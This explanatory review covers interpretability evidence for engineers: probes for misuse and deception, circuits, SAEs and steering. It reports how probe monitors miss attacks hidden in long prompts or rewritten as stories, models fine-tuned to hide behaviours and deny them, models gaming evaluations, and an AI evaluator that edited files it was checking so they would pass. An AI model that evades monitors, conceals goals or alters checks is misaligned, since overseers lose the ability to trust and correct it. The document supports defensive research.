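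In separate tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe alone was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier. The probe and Haiku shared fewer mistakes than Haiku and another language model did, so combining the probe with Haiku worked better than combining two language models. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through than probes that read every layer. The team cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the tests don't cover very long conversations.

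### Longer prompts and new kinds of attack

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main problem was prompt length. To test the probes on long prompts, the team hid such requests among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code.

Averaging scores over tokens fails on these prompts because the many ordinary tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Suppose each harmful token scores 4, each ordinary token scores −1 and the threshold is 0. A prompt with 50 tokens of each kind averages 1.5 and triggers an alarm. With another 900,000 ordinary tokens, the average falls to almost exactly −1 and the attack triggers no alarm.

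Taking the highest token score instead of the average would catch the attack, but it would also flag more long harmless prompts, because they have more chances to contain one high-scoring token. As a compromise, the team computes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window, using weights from a learned attention step, and takes the highest average. This probe also includes a small MLP, so it is no longer strictly linear.

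| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 21.93% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
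| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

In the weighted error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, the windowed probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash's output for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

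Training directly on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The team trained each probe design from 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Choosing the best seed helped far less than changing how the probe combined tokens.

The windowed probe still often failed on a new kind of input. It missed 2.4% of attacks altered with known jailbreaks, but 42.5% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Flash missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini, but that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

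The evidence supports using a probe as a first filter for misuse. Engineers should test it at the longest prompt length the product accepts, because a probe that works well on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones.

### Probes for deception

A second monitor can check the text for a harmful request. But a lie may look exactly like an honest answer, so a probe that detected lying would provide information that a monitor couldn't get from reading the output.

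The best-known attempt is by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the model receives an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, followed by the same factual statement in both cases. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions using the model's activations. It ignores the last five tokens, so it uses the activations on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the statement true or false. This is meant to make it detect the intention to deceive rather than the falsehood.

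The probe generalised well, distinguishing deceptive from honest answers with an AUC above 0.96 in tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. But it also flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

The probe's best-known detection rate depended on how the threshold was set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and found that the released code had chosen the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores an answer by averaging over all its tokens. When they corrected this, detection of lies in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, at an intended false-alarm rate of 1%.

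#### Other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. The average AUC was 0.689. The highest was 0.984, on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, and the lowest was 0.374, on questions where the model was under pressure to contradict the answer it would otherwise give. An AUC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because an honest answer received a higher deception score than a lie about 63% of the time.

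Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these lies, but a direction that worked for one kind of lie often failed on another. The instruction used in training explained 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the facts did. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but the team chose the instructions after seeing the test results.

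Transfer between topics can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to detect lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored a perfect 1.0 on the other two. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the game. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites a similar problem, that probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones such as "The sky is not blue".

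#### Lies learned in training

Developers worry most about models that have learned during training to conceal something. To study this, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to hide particular behaviours, producing 13 test models. One treated the user as a woman. It used feminine word endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

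The comparison covered the original deception probe and a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies the prompt asked for | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
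| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Part of the original probe's failure comes from its threshold. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. Fine-tuning can't explain all of the drop, because the probe was also at chance when a prompt told an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on that prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused that probe's later decline.

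A language model that read the test models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but this result is somewhat circular because the team had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so anyone building a test set for a deception detector must first establish what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Asking the model doesn't provide reliable labels. When Cooney and colleagues questioned an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, it falsely claimed to have them 17.5 to 20% of the time.

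### What a clean result rules out before release

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses that people hope for from lie detectors. One is helping auditors decide where to look, which needs only a moderate signal. They consider the more ambitious use, supporting a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal", far out of reach.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is hiding a goal. A probe would flag 40% of models that hide one and 10% of models that don't, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If the probe finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal is

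(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.069.

The clean result has lowered the developer's estimate from 10% to about 7%.

Behavioural tests have a different weakness. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Cooney and colleagues cite reports of strategic behaviour during evaluations, including one about an open-weight model that gamed tests of its alignment. They warn that a model could also make its lies easy to detect in a test and save subtler ones for later, though they know of no study of this.

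Developers can investigate evaluation awareness in two ways. They can train a probe to measure whether the model represents its situation as a test, even if it never says so. They can also subtract the corresponding steering vector from the model's activations and rerun the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 1,000 runs normally, in 20 with the vector subtracted, and in 3 with a random vector of the same length subtracted. If its answers remain coherent, the model probably misbehaved less in the original test because it recognised it as a test, so the original result understated how often it misbehaves.

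If the count stays at 2 in all three conditions, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the vector may have removed only part of the recognition. A fall in the probe's score wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since subtracting a vector close to the probe's direction lowers the score automatically. The probe could also have learned the writing style of tests, much as the one in *Rift* may have learned the fiction game.

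Rare behaviour is hard to exclude even if the suppression works perfectly. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 cases in a million similar requests. Such a test can rule out frequent misbehaviour in the situations it covers, but not misbehaviour that is rare or that needs a trigger the testers didn't think of.

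Cooney and colleagues propose a harder test for detectors, in which one team trains models to evade a probe and another team tries to catch them. None of their test models had learned to evade a detector, so even the low scores above may overstate how well detectors would work on a model that has.

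## From a circuit to a claim about the whole model

In each of the nine cases so far, the evidence supports a narrower claim than many readers would like to make. The table's third column uses the first section's terms: retest (new prompts or methods), transfer (other models) and prediction (something not yet measured).

| Finding | Strongest claim that holds | How it was reproduced | Broader claim that failed or remains unproven |
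|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Many models have heads that continue repeated sequences, and removing enough of them usually destroys copying | Retest and transfer | These heads do most few-shot learning in large models |
| Indirect-object circuit | In GPT-2 small, name movers copy a name and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the subject | Retest, partial transfer | The 26 heads fully explain the behaviour, including its errors |
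| Automated circuit search | The selected connections are enough for a behaviour on the tested prompts | Retest of what circuits do, less so of which edges they contain | The search finds the only circuit for the task |
| Stored facts | Changing an MLP layer can change the answer to a direct question | Retest and transfer | Tracing a fact shows which layer to edit |
| SAE features | Some features have labels that hold up when researchers read and change them | Transfer, partial retest with new seeds | An SAE gives a complete list of a model's features |
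| Single neurons | Many neurons are easier to describe than researchers had assumed | Related results in other models, but no repeat of the main count | About 90% of neuron poles have one main function |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the rhyme in one couplet and adds along parallel paths | Prediction within Claude, partial transfer of the rhyme result | Language models generally plan their rhymes |
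| Steering | Adding a vector can shift a behaviour on average | Transfer | The vector is the model's own concept of the behaviour |
| Probes | A probe is a cheap first filter for misuse | Retest and transfer | A clean probe result shows that a model is not lying |

Most claims that hold are about what a part of the model does on the inputs researchers tested. Broader claims also assume, for example, that no other explanation fits as well or that other models work the same way, and the original experiments rarely tested those assumptions.

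### Two explanations for one network

A tiny network can compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Its first neuron adds the inputs. Its second neuron adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is the first neuron's activation minus twice the second's.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
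| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two explanations fit every row. One is that the first neuron detects "at least one input is 1", the second detects "both are 1", and the output combines them. The other is that an activation of 1 in the first neuron already means "exactly one input is 1", and the rest of the network only converts this answer into the right format.

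We can distinguish these explanations by intervening on the first neuron. We run the network on inputs 1 and 1, but set that neuron's activation to 1, its value on inputs 0 and 1. If the neuron held the answer, the output should become 1. Instead, the network outputs 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which counts as 0 if we treat any output below one half as 0. The explanation that combines two detectors predicts this correctly, because at least one input is still 1 and the second neuron still signals "both".

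Interventions can leave more than one possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tried to list every explanation that met the field's usual standards. They ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each of these had, on average, about 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to swaps exactly as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

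When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

These networks are far smaller than any language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but argue that someone would have to show why. In their one larger test, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Automated searches in language models also return different circuits from run to run, but this could be because the search is noisy or because several circuits are valid.

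### Mappings that do the work themselves

In a language model, one neuron rarely holds an intermediate value by itself. Researchers therefore learn a reversible mapping φ, which rewrites an activation h in new coordinates. They take the coordinates that should hold the value, replace them with those from another input, and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen coordinates replaced).

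The score is the share of these swaps after which the model gives the answer the proposed algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the activation space.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

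- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

If a layer still contains the whole input, a flexible enough φ can compute the algorithm's answer and map it to an activation that produces that answer, so the match reflects what φ can compute.

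The experiments went further than the theorem by also finding matches in networks that could not do the task. They compared Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters to a simple algorithm for naming the indirect object, which records whether the names come in the order A B A or A B B. With a nonlinear φ, even models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping gave an almost perfect match at every stage of training. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

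The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. A high score on new prompts that reuse the training names is therefore weak evidence. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings only where there is reason to think the model stores the information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex φ may be.

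### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Linear interventions can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change an activation along a single direction v, of length 1. If a is the activation on the Louvre prompt from the first section and b the one on the Colosseum prompt, the patched activation is

b + (v · a − v · b)v.

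Let a be (1, 0) and b be (−1, 0). Suppose later layers ignore the first number, and a positive second number raises the logit of "Paris". The second number is 0 for both landmarks, so this component doesn't help the model distinguish them, and copying all of a into the Colosseum run has no effect.

But if researchers patch only along v = (0.71, 0.71), the result changes. The activations' dot products with v are 0.71 for the Louvre and −0.71 for the Colosseum, so the patch adds about 1.41 × v, or (1, 1), and the activation becomes (0, 1). This makes "Paris" more likely. The direction v distinguishes the landmarks, and patching along it changes the answer, even though the model doesn't normally use v to choose the city. The patch converts a difference that later layers ignore into a signal along a direction that is usually inactive.

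In GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues searched one MLP layer for the most effective direction. They found one that seemed to encode the position of the names, although the layer contributed almost nothing to the circuit. The layer may contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but the researchers consider this implausible as a general explanation because they expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

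The same algebra may explain why fact editing works in so many layers. A rank-one edit to an MLP layer has about the same effect as a patch along one direction, so it can succeed by activating a normally unused pathway even if the layer never stored the fact.

Zhengxuan Wu and others replied to this criticism. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued in part that a direction that lets researchers predict and control the output is useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model normally works. That is a fair defence of a steering vector, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know why the unmodified model gave an answer, because the pathway may have played no part in it.

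### Controls with the meaning removed

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a faulty statistical analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. It argues that claims about the inside of a network are statistical and causal inferences and need to be tested as such. It also argues that, for many common questions, more than one explanation fits the record of a network's computation, so correcting the statistics alone won't solve the problem.

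Both SAE descriptions and flexible mappings have scored well on untrained networks. Comparing against an untrained network tests only whether a method needs a trained model to score well. It can't establish that a component represents one particular thing.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used a more specific control to study whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The paper added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. The sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Yet in three of the four models tested, the explanations gave the expert's opinion as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases.

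The hidden cue might still have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. In the most promising test, a direction in activation space predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95. Changing activations along that direction shifted next-token probabilities during the explanation more than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction the same way, but with the cue labels scrambled. Changing activations along this one produced 61 to 76% of the original effect.

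If the real direction shifts a score by 10 points and the scrambled one shifts it by 7, only 3 points can be attributed to the cue. If the only control had been a random direction, as is common in steering experiments, the result would have looked convincing. The real and scrambled directions must also change the activations by similar amounts. In a fourth model, one test passed the control but didn't meet this condition, so the cause was still unclear. Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude from the failed tests that explanations ignore the cue, because the cue could act through an untested pathway.

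### The same request in other words

An explanation that is sound for one prompt may not hold when the prompt is reworded. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who blocks requests when features for growing a pathogen are active. After a small rewording, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

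Researchers tested SAEs and transcoders on five model families by comparing the 20 most active features before and after rewording the input. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the average Jaccard index was 0.54 for a Gemma 2 2B SAE (about 14 of 20 features shared) and 0.13 for a GPT-2 SAE (four or five shared). Some of this change may be correct, because the models' predictions also depend on wording. In one test, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the predicted next token 21% of the time.

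To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff measured how far the SAE can depart from the model. They call an SAE δ-equivalent to the model in a region of activation space if, for every activation h in it,

the largest entry of |h − SAE(h)| is at most δ.

If h is (2.0, −1.0) and the SAE returns (1.6, −0.9), the largest error is 0.4, so δ must be at least 0.4. Sampling activations can only give a lower limit on δ. Ladner and Althoff also used a formal verifier, software that calculates an upper limit on the error across the whole region, including unsampled activations.

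For GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. The lower limit also grew, so an overly cautious verifier can't fully explain the increase. In layer 1, the SAE's certified error was below 1, but rewording changed the model's own activations by similar amounts.

The paper certifies one layer at a time, mostly in GPT-2, and builds each region from sampled activations instead of following every possible rewording through the model. The regions are still too small to join into a guarantee for the whole model. For layer 6 of the GPT-2 SAE, they would have to be about five times larger. Such a guarantee would also leave out anything the SAE has no feature for. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that mechanistic interpretability is impossible.

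Training the layer-6 SAE against the verifier's bound cut the certified error by about 90% and left only about 14 features active on average. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 under rewording. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording.

### What carries over to another model

Researchers who find a mechanism in one model have a sample of one. Trott compares the problem to generalising from a few people to human cognition, and points out that nobody has defined what a representative sample of language models would be. The models available for study exist for particular commercial or research reasons, so testing several popular ones doesn't make the sample representative.

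His experiment with previous-token heads compared models that share their training data, which is the easiest comparison. When the heads formed transferred between models better than where they formed. The curves for how the heads developed during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. But even in the 14-million-parameter model, the heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

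Trott also suggests why some mechanisms transfer better than others. Induction heads work directly on tokens, and copying an earlier sequence helps predict the next token, so training should favor them in almost any language model. By the same reasoning, we have less reason to expect two models to share a mechanism for a category that people defined, such as sycophancy, although the steering results show that related directions can exist in several models.

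Better automated tools could make transfer less important by letting researchers analyse every new model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the mechanisms they found are alike. For him, two circuits strictly need only share a function to count as the same, and timing, position and connections are additional evidence.

### Reasons for optimism

Some of the same experiments suggest that trained models may be easier to explain than the worst cases imply. In the XOR study, networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations than networks that learned one, up to about four gates. A language model uses the same parts for many tasks, which could rule out explanations that fit only one task. But the number of valid explanations also grows with network size, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger in a large model.

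Training also seems to put information in more accessible forms. In the Pythia experiment, simpler mappings were enough as training continued, and linear mappings became more successful roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear storage but admit they can't formally justify the inference.

Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small that does appear to carry the position of the names. They checked its role against the circuit that researchers had already traced by hand. Searching for a direction can therefore succeed when there is independent evidence about where to look.

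Another approach is to build models that are easier to understand. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, have most of their connections set to zero, so a circuit has fewer possible routes. Researchers can then study the model's computation directly, without a substitute such as an SAE. Ladner and Althoff cite this work but note that methods for tracing circuits in the model itself do not yet scale to frontier language models. Researchers also need a separate test to show that an ordinary model does the same thing as a circuit found in a sparse one.

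### Rerunning the research

Many weaknesses are much simpler than these. Bai and colleagues found a failure rate of over 90%, but AI agents produced most of their sample, so it is not a rate for published papers. The individual failures are still informative. One agent that tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another called a circuit important even though removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. One repository written by people lacked the code for its probes and its tests against attacks.

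Human reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours per project looking for such errors, and often more than three hours on projects done by people. An AI evaluator that could run the code found 67 of the 87 problems that the reviewers identified and 51 that they missed. When it could only read the code, or saw only the report, its agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass.

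Rerunning code would not resolve a disagreement over what the results mean. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could attach replications, negative results and criticism to a paper at any time, and trace which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. Much of this information is now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where an engineer who wants to use a finding is unlikely to see it. Lan and colleagues also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound.

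## What to check before an engineering decision rests on a finding

How strong a finding has to be depends on the decision. To debug one wrong answer, an engineer only needs to know that a component matters on that prompt. Activation patching can show this, and so can an attribution graph followed by an intervention. A false lead wastes some time, but the engineer will test the eventual fix separately.

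Engineers can use a probe to monitor traffic for harmful requests if its output correlates reliably with them and its false-alarm rate is low enough given how rare such requests are. This use doesn't require a claim about the model's mechanism.

To change a model's behaviour, engineers need a causal finding that holds across the inputs the product receives. The edit or steering vector has to produce the intended change and little else, but it doesn't have to match a concept the model already uses.

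To argue that a model is safe to release, engineers need the strongest claim, one that holds even for inputs nobody has tested. None of the nine findings supports such a claim. Internal evidence can still justify stopping a release, for instance if a model misbehaves more often once researchers suppress its ability to recognize tests. Finding no such problem adds much less to the case for release.

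### Seven checks, in order

The field has no agreed standards for such checks, as Lan and colleagues point out, so a team has to set its own pass marks before it sees the results. The marks below are suggestions. A probe used only for monitoring doesn't change the model, so it doesn't need the fourth and sixth checks.

1. Try a simple baseline, such as a better prompt, a plain probe or a classifier that sees only the text. Prompting beat every steering method in AxBench. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes for harmful requests beat a text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest, where harmless prompts also contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). On a second test set the margin was as small as 0.03. *Pass:* the finding helps more than the best baseline on new data, or equally at much lower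 cost.
2. Compare with random controls that change the activations by a similar amount. Include directions fitted to scrambled labels, since one of these reproduced most of the effect that Eftekharizadeh measured. *Pass:* the real effect is larger than all of 19 controls. A direction no better than the controls would come first only one time in 20.
3. Use held-out prompts in another format. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and it caught only 19 to 34% of those in the second set. *Pass:* at least half of the original effect remains without retuning.
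4. Repeat the test with a second ablation method, such as averages instead of zeros, because the result can depend on the method. Lan and colleagues also warn that measuring probabilities instead of logits can reverse the ranking of components. *Pass:* at least half of the effect remains under both methods, and both measures support the same conclusion.
5. Run several seeds and resample the prompts, because SAEs and circuit searches vary from run to run. *Pass:* at least four of five runs support the same decision.
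6. Measure side effects on unrelated tasks and on inputs the model already handles correctly. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that one steering method cut performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 47% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Other methods made models much easier to jailbreak. *Pass:* every loss stays within a limit the product can tolerate.
7. Test again after every fine-tune, quantisation or model update, on the exact version that users will get. *Pass:* the finding meets the same marks as before.

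### Probes after an update

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the same models. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe target, update, layer and seed.

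The probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of combinations after quantisation, but in 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 54% after QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model. About one in seven of the combinations with fine-tuning ended with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of combinations for probes that detect personal data, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes.

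AUC understates how much a probe's performance drops in practice. For harmfulness probes, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the median share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Retraining the probe on the new model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had mostly survived. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones. This repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient, since a case passed if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70.

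Tsatsos found much less damage. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The two studies may be compatible, because Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest, and because Tsatsos selected a good layer for each model while Duan tested six fixed layers.

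In the successor models, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in the probe's AUC. An engineer should therefore test the probe on the successor model instead of comparing directions.

Comparing directions has another problem, which is that two estimates of the same direction differ by chance. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates the cosine similarity to expect when each estimate uses half of the data:

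expected cosine ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + 4d ÷ (nρ²)),

where n is the number of prompts per class, d the number of dimensions and ρ the distance between the class averages, measured in units of the spread within a class. With n = 89, d = 1,536 and ρ = 61.3, the result is 0.982.

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the refusal direction after quantization to 8 bits had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the original model's direction, so Varshney detected no movement. At 4 bits the similarity was 0.965, clearly below the 0.980 between estimates from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model. That is a real rotation of about 15°, though Tsatsos's results suggest a probe could still work after it.

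A threshold can also stop working while the AUC stays the same. Varshney shifted every score in artificial data by a constant. This left the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) proposes probes that can be moved between models, even models from different families. The probe's input is the set of angles between an activation and the activations of several hundred reference examples, which makes inputs comparable across models. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC. However, on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so a transferred probe still needs testing on each new model.

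### SAE features and steering vectors after an update

SAE features seem more fragile than probes under quantisation. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Duan ran the same text through Gemma 2 2B before and after rounding its weights. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two runs had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

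| Bits per weight | Surviving features | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

When quantized to 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original, but almost a fifth of the features had degraded. Features with weak peak activations were the most likely to degrade. The study used the simplest kind of rounding, and more careful methods may do less damage.

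Fine-tuning often degrades an SAE's overall performance less. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on base Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. But for the first Gemma 2B, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports successful transfer at every layer tested except the deepest in Dream-7B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens.

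After a model is fine-tuned, a sparse autoencoder may still reconstruct its activations well overall even if some feature labels no longer fit. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features. An engineer short of time could compare feature activations before and after fine-tuning and retest the labels of the features that changed most.

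There is less evidence on steering vectors. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) built a new vector at each precision in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new vectors' cosine similarity to the full-precision ones was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. For the same change in sentiment, steering reduced mathematical accuracy about as much at 8 bits as at full precision, but the 4-bit result was inconclusive. Bhandari and Wade did not test whether a vector built at full precision works in a quantised model.

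In one study, quantisation to 4 bits alone cut Mistral's accuracy on mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5%. Engineers should therefore compare steered and unsteered models at the same precision, or they may blame steering for damage that quantisation caused.

A vector can lose much of its effect when reused in a related model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematical performance in instruction-tuned or mathematics models gave the corresponding base models 28 to 74% of the gain from the base models' own vectors.

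*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined steering vectors written permanently into a model's weights. Later fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of this edit, but in some cases much of the old behaviour returned. Checking that the edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't show that it still works. Training can also change the mechanism itself. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that training on written reasoning about safety decisions produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models they studied.

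### An invented example: wrong refund answers

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. Its chatbot receives 200 emails from customers who ask for a refund after the deadline, and it wrongly promises one in 120 replies. The team finds an SAE feature labelled "refund problems" that is more active in the wrong replies. Setting the feature to zero cuts the wrong promises to 40, so the team plans to disable it in the live product. These figures are made up.

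| Check | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Restating the 30-day rule in the prompt leaves 90 wrong promises | Pass |
| Random control | The best of 19 similar features leaves 111 | Pass |
| Another format | In 200 chat messages, wrong promises fall from 110 to 45 | Pass |
| Second ablation method | Using the feature's average instead of zero leaves 52 | Pass |
| Several seeds | Four of five new SAEs have a matching feature, and disabling it leaves 38 to 61 | Pass |
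| Side effects | Among 200 customers who are entitled to a refund, wrongful refusals rise from 6 to 94 | Fail |

The feature promotes refunds whether or not the customer is entitled to one. The original 200 emails couldn't show this because none of those customers was entitled to a refund.

If 100 of every 1,000 requests come too late, the unmodified chatbot makes 87 mistakes (60 wrong promises and 27 wrongful refusals). With the feature disabled, it makes 443 (20 wrong promises and 423 wrongful refusals), so the team drops its plan.

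The finding is still useful for debugging because it suggests that the model grants refunds without properly checking the date. To test this, the team changes only the order date in the 200 emails, from 45 days ago to 10, and the decision changes in just 12 replies. The engineers then have ordinary code compare the dates and add "eligible" or "not eligible" to the prompt. This leaves 5 wrong promises in the 200 late requests and 4 wrongful refusals in the 200 valid ones, or about 21 mistakes per 1,000 requests.

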